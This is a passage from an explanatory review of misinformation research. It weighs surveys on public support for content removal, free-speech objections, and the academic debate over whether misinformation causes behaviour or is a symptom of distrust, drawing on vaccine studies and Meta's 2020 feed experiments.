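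The removal rates probably overstate how much deletion people want. Respondents could not choose to label a post, so those who wanted a milder response had to choose between removing it and doing nothing. For accounts, respondents could choose a warning, and this was the most common choice, at 31% to 37% depending on the topic. Respondents also knew that the posts were false or misleading and what they had led to, which moderators rarely know. The sample somewhat underrepresented Republicans, which probably raised the totals a little.

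### Surveys in other countries

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would loosen its moderation in the name of free expression. In *What People Want from Platforms Isn’t What Musk and Zuckerberg Are Selling*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2025) used a survey conducted in ten countries in October and November 2024 to argue that most people want something else.

They asked people to place themselves on a scale from 0 (moderation keeps the platform completely free of misinformation) to 10 (anyone can post anything). Most people leaned towards 0, with the United States as the outlier. This matches the Center's finding only loosely, because 0 stood for moderation that works perfectly. People who would choose a platform without misinformation might feel differently about one that also deletes some accurate posts.

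The other questions in the survey were less about misinformation. *Majority support moderation on social media platforms* (2025), the Technical University of Munich's summary of the results, reports that 79% of respondents, and 63% of Americans, wanted platforms to remove incitement to violence. Asked who should be responsible for safety online, 35% said platforms, 31% said individual citizens and 30% said governments.

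A later article, *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2026), reports an experiment on hate speech that appears to come from the same survey. Respondents saw a post calling people "filthy animals", and their options included a label, reduced visibility, removal and suspension. Overall, 72.4% chose removal or suspension, ranging from 56.1% in the United States to 82.1% in France, while about 21% preferred a label or reduced visibility. In every country, people who put free speech ahead of preventing harm were less likely to choose removal or suspension.

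Hate speech may also divide Americans less than misinformation does. *Illusory interparty disagreement* reports a December 2023 experiment with 3,357 people in the US, in which Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on which hateful posts to remove but did not realize it. The two parties agree less about false claims on elections or the climate, so support for removing hate speech does not imply support for removing misinformation.

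### The free-speech objections

The experiment is useful for judging whether the public would accept a rule, but majority support cannot show that removing a post is right, because free-speech rights exist partly to protect what most people would rather not hear. Kozyreva and colleagues accept that public preferences are not the only benchmark. They want to know them because a few unelected people at private companies currently make the rules, and users who find those rules arbitrary will not accept them. In the Max Planck Society's *Free speech vs. harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva says this power makes platforms "arbiters of free speech".

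Kozyreva and colleagues draw that case from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows limits on liberty to prevent harm to others, and they apply it to direct and imminent harm. The experiment states that the posts led to deaths or injuries, which makes the principle easy to apply. The consequences of real posts are much harder to establish, as they acknowledge, so few individual posts would clearly meet Mill's test. They also mention the argument that freedom of speech does not include "freedom of reach", meaning that a platform need not amplify everything people may say. This argument supports showing a post to fewer people more than it supports deleting it.

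Moderators also make mistakes, and the critics' own exposure figures strengthen this objection. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite software that separates true from false items with about 83% accuracy. Suppose it is equally accurate on both and that 5% of posts are false, the share that Acerbi, Altay and Mercier assumed in their 2022 model. Out of 1,000 posts, the software would catch about 42 of the 50 false ones and wrongly flag about 162 of the other 950, so roughly four out of five flagged posts would be flagged by mistake. That proportion rises as misinformation becomes rarer. Human reviewers could correct many of the errors, but deleting posts automatically because the software flagged them would be indefensible.

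Human judgment can fail too. During the pandemic, some platforms restricted or banned discussion of the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, and some experts called the theory impossible. The origin of the virus is now an open question. These platforms and experts mistakenly treated an unsettled claim as false, with no confession or leaked document to settle it. The Cato Institute argues that the suppression damaged trust in public health institutions once credible evidence for the theory emerged.

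Governments abuse the power to declare speech false, and American officials of both parties have tried to use it:

- In 2024 Florida's Department of Health threatened television stations that ran an advertisement for abortion rights, calling it false and dangerous. A judge ruled against the state.
- California passed a law against deceptive AI-generated election material after a parody of Kamala Harris's voice went viral. A federal judge blocked most of it while a lawsuit continued.

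Lewandowsky and colleagues share this fear, and hardly anyone in this academic dispute defends state bans on false speech. They write that a law against fake news designed by Trump and his allies might be the worst response to misinformation, and they question how democratic such laws are in countries including Hungary, India and Singapore. Kozyreva and colleagues point to Russia, which in 2022 introduced prison terms of up to 15 years for contradicting the official account of the war in Ukraine.

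These objections are strong against removing posts, but most of the measures Ecker and colleagues defend in *Nature* remove nothing and also appear in the 2024 toolbox. A mistaken correction can mislead people, but the original post stays up and its author can answer. Accuracy prompts and small delays before sharing do not require anyone to decide what is false. Prebunking that teaches people to recognize scapegoating or false dilemmas can also avoid judging particular claims.

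Some critics object to these measures as well. Ecker and colleagues quote one complaint that such interventions limit public debate "paternalistically" and "stealthily", and reply that the aim is to educate people. The reply is convincing for a video that viewers can skip, but less so for a delay that a platform imposes on everyone, though the delay lasts a few seconds. Uscinski and colleagues raise the more practical problem that some training in spotting false claims also makes people more hesitant to believe true ones.

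Prebunking by governments deserves more suspicion than Ecker and colleagues give it. They praise the Biden administration for warning in early 2022 that Vladimir Putin would invent Ukrainian aggression to justify an invasion. That warning was accurate, but a government could use the same technique to discredit a true accusation before anyone makes it.

Ecker and colleagues' defense of education cannot justify deleting posts either. They end by inviting platforms to help, voluntarily or under regulation such as the EU's Digital Services Act, but don't say how much removal they would accept. In "Liars know they are lying", Lewandowsky and colleagues list removing unacceptable content among the ways to protect the public, and cite the Center's experiment as evidence of public support. To justify removing content, they need the harm argument.

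### Political pressure on researchers

Lewandowsky and colleagues distinguish the scholarly critique from a political campaign by Republicans in Congress, led by Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. Jordan and his allies claimed that researchers belonged to a "censorship industrial complex" that helped the Biden administration suppress conservative views. The committee subpoenaed several prominent academics.

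Kate Starbird of the University of Washington was one target of the campaign, which was conducted in the name of free speech. Her accusers said that she and her colleagues had helped censor 22 million tweets. The researchers had in fact collected 22 million tweets for analysis and flagged about 3,000 of them as possible violations of Twitter's rules. Starbird says the campaign has silenced many people who would otherwise speak out about disinformation.

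Some worries about contact between governments and platforms may be legitimate. Lewandowsky and colleagues accept that free speech is at stake whenever a government gets involved in managing misinformation. In July 2023, a federal judge in Louisiana severely restricted the Biden administration's contacts with social media companies and several research groups. The Supreme Court suspended the order that October. In June 2024, it ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether officials had gone too far.

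The Cato Institute objects to public funding of misinformation research but says that private organizations should be free to study the subject. It cites an estimate that the US government spent $267 million on misinformation-related grants between fiscal years 2021 and 2024, and it argues that such funding will favor one political side. Cutting the grants would also affect the field's critics, since the National Science Foundation funded Uscinski and colleagues' article too.

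In Germany, the pressure has come from campaigners. In November 2025 liber-net, a group that opposes what it sees as online censorship, published the report "The Censorship Network". According to UnHerd (2025), liber-net counted €105.6 million of German government spending on "speech regulation" between 2016 and 2025. Racket News' *The Censorship Industrial Complex's Power Grip in Germany* reports that the network includes about 330 organizations and 425 grants, and describes a database that rates organizations' support of censorship from one to five flags. Neither article mentions the Center.

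The label "censorship" covers very different activities here. One recipient of the money is a research consortium that develops AI tools for verifying digital media, and verification does not remove content. Another is HateAid, which the German government has certified as a "trusted flagger". Platforms must give priority to its reports of illegal content, and these reports can lead directly to removal.

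In Network Affects' *Berlin Launch of the German Censorship Network*, Andrew Lowenthal, who runs liber-net, blames an "authoritarian Centre" that works with liberals and progressives against populists on both sides, rather than describing the network as the left censoring the right. Concern about free speech in Germany does not depend on his account. heise online's *Internet freedom in free fall* reports that the US organization Freedom House also marked the country down in 2025, partly because of growing self-censorship and prosecutions over memes about politicians. Those prosecutions fall under criminal law and could end without anyone having to stop studying misinformation or teaching people to check sources.

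## Whether misinformation is a cause or a symptom

The argument for removing posts, and much of the argument for milder measures, depends on misinformation changing what people do. The two camps debated this in *American Psychologist* through an article, a commentary and a reply.

### The exchange in *American Psychologist*

In *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024) argue against two claims they call minimizing. The first is that misinformation is too rare to matter. They answer that it is not negligible under a reasonably inclusive definition, so the dispute over definitions arises here too. The second is that misinformation has no causal influence on notable political or behavioral outcomes. They answer that it affects important beliefs and behaviors. The article appeared online in December 2024 and in print in September 2025.

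In *Misinformation is a symptom*, Altay and Mercier (2026) agree that misinformation should not be ignored and that it shapes the specific false beliefs people hold, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. But they do not think this shows that misinformation makes people refuse vaccines. In their view, distrust and polarization lead some people both to accept claims against vaccines and to refuse vaccination, so the belief and the refusal occur together without one causing the other.

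Altay had earlier made the point more cautiously in PsyPost's *new research highlights the misinformation on misinformation research*, calling misinformation "largely a symptom of deeper problems", which does not rule out some effect.

The same seven authors replied in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* (Tay, van der Linden and colleagues, 2026). They argue that misinformation can worsen problems such as distrust, and that those problems can make people more likely to believe misinformation. They also want researchers to count indirect effects. If a false story makes someone distrust doctors, and that distrust leads them to refuse a vaccine a year later, the story contributed to the refusal even if they have forgotten it.

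The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Both accept that misinformation produces particular false beliefs, that distrust makes people receptive to it, and that it deserves attention. They disagree about how much behavior would change if people saw less of it.

### A world without misinformation

Tay and colleagues had already called the choice between symptom and cause a false dichotomy in January 2024. Their main argument relies on a counterfactual view of causation, in which one thing causes another if the second would have been different without the first. If misinformation were merely a symptom, its complete disappearance would change nothing, which they find clearly implausible. People invent some false beliefs, such as superstitions, on their own, but the belief that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism would hardly have spread if the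 media had not given fraudulent research so much coverage.

The argument also allows for several causes at once. A fire needs both a lit match and oxygen, but we usually blame the match, because oxygen is always there and whoever struck the match should have known that. Tay and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to people who spread vaccine misinformation among a distrustful public.

This defeats the strictest version of the symptom view, but Altay and Mercier do not hold that version. They could reply that without the autism story, distrustful parents would have found another reason to refuse. The counterfactual argument cannot show how many would have done so.

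An invented example shows why the question is hard to settle by observation. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people distrust the health authorities. Of these, 80% see vaccine misinformation and 50% refuse the vaccine. Of the other 800, 10% see it and 5% refuse. The table compares a world where exposure has no effect with one where it raises everyone's chance of refusing by five percentage points.

| Group | People | Refusals if exposure has no effect | Refusals if exposure adds five points |
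|---|---|---|---|
| Distrustful, exposed | 160 | 80 | 88 |
| Distrustful, not exposed | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Others, exposed | 80 | 4 | 8 |
| Others, not exposed | 720 | 36 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 152 |

Even if misinformation has no effect, 84 of the 240 exposed people refuse (35%), compared with 56 of the 760 unexposed (about 7%). If it does have an effect, 40% of the exposed and about 7% of the unexposed refuse. A researcher who found a large gap between the two groups would therefore learn almost nothing about whether misinformation had an effect. In the case where it does, treating the whole gap as an effect would attribute about 78 refusals to misinformation when it caused 12.

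The example also shows why the critics would rather work on trust. Removing all the misinformation would prevent 12 of the 152 refusals. If the 200 distrustful people became as trusting as everyone else, refusals would fall to 55. But nobody has a reliable way to restore trust, while a platform can remove a post in seconds. Some of the distrust is also deserved, since, as Tay and colleagues point out, some politicians, scientists and companies have behaved unethically.

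Indirect effects would raise the total. If misinformation also made 10 of the 80 exposed people in the trusting group distrustful, their chance of refusing would rise from 10% to 55%, adding four or five refusals to the 12. An experiment that measured people's intentions minutes after they read a post would miss these additional refusals.

### Effects on beliefs, attitudes and behavior

In *(Why) Is Misinformation a Problem?* (2023), Adams, Osman, Bechlivanidis and Meder reviewed 149 articles that discussed the causes or effects of misinformation, from eleven disciplines including computer science and philosophy. Most mentioned effects in the introduction, to explain why the research mattered, or in the conclusion, to explain its implications. Adams and colleagues found only weak evidence that misinformation directly leads to harmful behavior, and suspected that researchers had sometimes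 mistaken correlation for causation.

Adams and colleagues attribute the alarm about misinformation to people deciding among themselves online what is true, instead of relying on established institutions. In their view, observers find this threatening partly because the internet makes it so visible. They see no clear evidence that people do this more than they used to.

Their review is a fair warning about the literature up to 2022, but it does not show that misinformation is harmless. They chose articles largely by citation count, and heavily cited articles are not necessarily the best tests of cause and effect.

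A statement for the American Psychological Association (APA) gives a more detailed account of health misinformation. Van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, separate the effects by outcome:

- The effects on beliefs are well established and typically very large.
- The effects on attitudes, such as trust in institutions, are modest.
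- The effects on intentions are small on average. In one randomized trial, five social media posts with misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines slightly reduced the number of people in Britain and the United States who would "definitely" get vaccinated.
- On behavior there are far fewer direct measurements. A systematic review found that health misinformation harmed beliefs, attitudes or intentions in 49% of studies, but few of the studies it covered measured what people did.

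Two of the statement's seven authors, van der Linden and Jon Roozenbeek, also belong to the group arguing with Altay and Mercier, so the statement is not a neutral assessment. Its findings still support part of the critics' case, since the effects are smaller for outcomes closer to action.

The best evidence against the symptom view in the statement comes from Italy. Researchers there used a quasi-experimental design, which imitates random assignment, and found that media coverage of the false link between the MMR vaccine and autism reduced childhood immunization. This change in behavior suggests that at least some parents would not have found another reason to refuse vaccination.

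The other behavioral studies are harder to interpret. One used data from 166 countries between 2000 and 2018 and found that a one-point rise on a five-point scale of foreign disinformation was associated with a two-percentage-point drop in vaccination. But countries targeted by more disinformation may have been changing in other ways that affected vaccination. A meta-analysis found that conspiracy beliefs had small effects on behavior during the pandemic, but also that behavior predicted later belief in conspiracy theories. This may be because people who have already decided not to wear a mask, for example, have a reason to welcome the claim that masks are useless.

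Tay and colleagues cite a study of American cable television that avoids this problem. A channel's position in the cable lineup varies more or less randomly from place to place and affects how many people watch it. Researchers used that variation to show that watching Fox News reduced social distancing early in the pandemic. Viewers' existing distrust cannot easily explain the result. But Fox News broadcasts opinion and accurate reports as well as falsehoods, so the study measures the effect of the whole channel, not of misinformation alone.

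Outside health, *The gateway (mis)belief model* cites an experiment in which misinformation about climate change made people less likely to take an easy action, signing a petition against global warming.

### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

The estimate that about 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated comes from *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024), which covers January to March 2021, the first months of the vaccine rollout.

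In experiments with 18,725 participants in total, the researchers measured how headlines from 130 vaccine stories changed people's intention to get vaccinated. Other people rated the headlines on features such as plausibility. The researchers used those ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links on Facebook, and then weighted each link by its number of views among about 233 million American users.

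False claims about the vaccine lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. But links that fact-checkers had flagged received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links, or 0.3%. The *Chicago Tribune* story about the doctor's death received more than six times as many views as all the flagged links.

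The researchers estimated that flagged links reduced vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per user and unflagged sceptical links by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. Across 233 million users, that is equivalent to roughly 117,000 people changing their minds because of flagged links and 5.3 million because of unflagged ones. The estimate of lost vaccinations is lower, at 3 million, presumably because some people who intend to get vaccinated never do.

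Participants in the experiments did not choose what to read, so the experiments avoid the problem in the invented example and provide good evidence that such headlines can change intentions. The national totals are much less certain, because they depend on a headline having about the same effect in a busy feed as in a survey, on the effects of many headlines adding up, and on those effects lasting until someone has to book an appointment. If the true effect were a tenth as large, it would still matter for public health, but removing flagged posts would achieve almost nothing.

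### What the Center's review measured

Tay and colleagues wrote in 2024 that studies had shown misinformation changing beliefs and behavior, and one of their two references was a review led by the Center. That review, *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022), examined 496 articles on digital media and politics. Hertwig and Lewandowsky were co-authors.

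The review does not support that claim, because in all 354 associations it compared, the possible cause was the use of digital media, such as reading news online or joining a social network. Misinformation was one of ten groups of outcomes. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found that people who used digital media more were often exposed to more misinformation, but this finding does not show how the misinformation affected them.

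Only 24 of the articles reported causal evidence. Like the correlational studies, these mostly found that digital media increased political participation and knowledge, but also polarization, and reduced trust. In one American field experiment, researchers set people's browsers to open on partisan news sites. They found no evidence of a substantial shift in political opinions, but did find a long-term loss of trust in mainstream media.

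Altay and Mercier treat distrust and polarization as the deeper problems that make misinformation appealing. If digital media make both worse, the platforms that spread misinformation also cause part of the deeper problem, and fixing it might mean changing how they work as well as restoring trust in governments. *Fractured Reality*, which Altay and the Center's researchers signed together, takes a similar position.

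A 2025 replication extended the evidence to March 2024 and reached the same conclusions. Lisa Oswald, who led the original review with Lorenz-Spreen, calls the growing evidence "correlative" in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The evidence is piling up*. She says researchers still urgently need to find out "What causes what?"

### Removing untrustworthy sources from feeds

*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Advances* on 29 July, is the largest direct test of exposure and its effects. The researchers first measured what all active American adults on the two platforms saw around the 2020 election, then ran an experiment on some of them. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, describes the figures and the study's limits in an article on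 the university's website.

The data covered 231 million Facebook accounts and 200 million Instagram accounts. A source counted as untrustworthy if Meta's fact-checking partners had found it publishing falsehoods at least twice. These sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram.

About 53 million Facebook accounts, or 23%, received nearly 80% of the content from untrustworthy sources. Exposure was more concentrated on Twitter in 2016, where 1% of users accounted for 80% of it. For the most exposed 2.5% of Facebook users, or nearly 6 million accounts, untrustworthy sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

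The researchers recruited nearly 16,000 consenting users. For three months around the election, half of them saw about 70% fewer posts from these sources in their feeds. The researchers measured ten outcomes on both Facebook and Instagram, including whether people believed false claims, how well they distinguished these from true ones, how polarized they were and how much they trusted the media. They found no measurable effect on any of the outcomes, even among people who had previously seen the most of these posts, though the estimates for that group are less precise.

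This result supports the symptom view, because random assignment rules out existing distrust as an explanation. Magdalena Wojcieszak, who co-wrote the study, interprets it much as Altay and Mercier might. She says in the University of Warsaw's *content exposure on social media* that people who encounter such content already hold strong views, which may lead them to seek it out.

Several features of the experiment limit what it can show:

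- From around early November 2020, Meta applied 63 emergency measures to reduce falsehoods for everyone. A re-analysis of a companion study estimated that they cut untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24%. The comparison group was therefore also seeing less than usual.
- The dose was small. The intervention removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, and 12 of roughly 1,050 on Instagram.
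- The participants were volunteers, who may differ from other users.
- The researchers could only remove sources that fact-checkers had detected, so misleading stories from mainstream newspapers probably stayed in the feeds.

Twelve of the thirty authors were current or former Meta employees, and the measurements relied on the company's systems. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text.

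An effect as large as the one in the invented example could also have gone unnoticed. In that example, removing 70% of the exposure would reduce refusals from 15.2% to about 14.4%. With 8,000 people in each group, a simple comparison would miss a difference of that size about two times in three. This is only a rough guide, because researchers can improve the odds of detecting a difference by adjusting for earlier answers. Still, "no measurable effect" does not rule out effects that would involve more than a million people nationally.

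The null result on beliefs does not necessarily contradict the very large effects in the APA statement, because the two kinds of study test different things. In a laboratory, researchers compare people who have just read a false claim with people who have not. The Facebook and Instagram users had been hearing political claims for years, and removing a claim from their feeds would not make them forget it or keep them from hearing it on television or from friends.

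Other experiments from the same project also found little effect. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political ads for six weeks from the feeds of randomly chosen users, in samples of 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. They detected no effect on political knowledge, polarization, turnout or the perceived legitimacy of the election. Either social media use over a few weeks or months matters little to established political views, or experiments of this length are poorly suited to detecting effects that build up slowly. The second possibility is hard to rule out, but people who believe in slow effects still need evidence for them.

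The experiment would be hard to repeat in the United States because Meta ended its third-party fact-checking there in April 2025. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues warn that exposure "could increase considerably" as a result, so the 2020 figures may no longer describe what Americans see.

### Shared standards of truth

Ecker, Spearing, Renée DiResta and Lewandowsky have since shifted the argument towards a different harm. In *Misinformation as strategy* (2026), they argue that people who spread falsehoods deliberately are often trying to create confusion, and that this use of misinformation has become more prominent. They think the damage lies in the loss of shared standards for deciding what is true, and in the distrust that follows. None of the Center's staff worked on the paper.

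Suppose a government is accused of bombing a hospital and its supporters offer five incompatible explanations. A reader may believe none of them and conclude that nobody can know what happened. A survey would find no false belief, but the government would have escaped blame. *The Liar's Dividend* (Brandus, 2026), a journalist's summary of the article, connects this to the advantage liars gain when people come to think the truth is unknowable.

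A related change concerns what people mean by honesty. Lewandowsky, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *When liars are considered honest*, distinguish honesty as accuracy from honesty as sincerity. A politician who says something false but seems to mean it is honest only in the second sense. If voters care mostly about sincerity, a fact-check will do little damage to a politician they consider sincere.

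This argument could explain why experiments on particular beliefs find so little effect, but it is harder to test. It also has the same problem of separating cause from symptom, because people who already distrust institutions may be the most attracted to the idea that nobody can know the truth. The Facebook and Instagram experiment is some evidence against a quick effect, since trust in the media and the ability to tell true from false did not change. But it is weak evidence about shared standards, because the people, politicians and broadcasters around each participant behaved as before.

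A better test would measure people's standards directly. Researchers could ask whether people accept strong evidence against their own side, whether they believe a true report as readily as before, and whether they punish a politician for a proven lie. They could then randomly assign people to see a consistent falsehood, a flood of contradictory claims or ordinary news over several weeks, and repeat the questions months later. If Ecker and colleagues are right, the contradictory claims should weaken people's standards even when nobody believes them.

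Experiments on individuals would still miss changes that spread through a whole society. To detect those changes, researchers would have to follow many communities over several years and see whether misinformation rises before or after standards decline. One possible comparison is between the United States, where Meta ended its fact-checking, and countries where it continued, though American politics changed in many other ways at the same time.

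Any such study would also have to separate the effects of misinformation from those of warnings about it. Tay and colleagues cite evidence that believing that election misinformation has misled other people makes people less satisfied with democracy. Someone who keeps hearing that the internet is full of lies might stop trusting accurate news even if they have seen few lies themselves.
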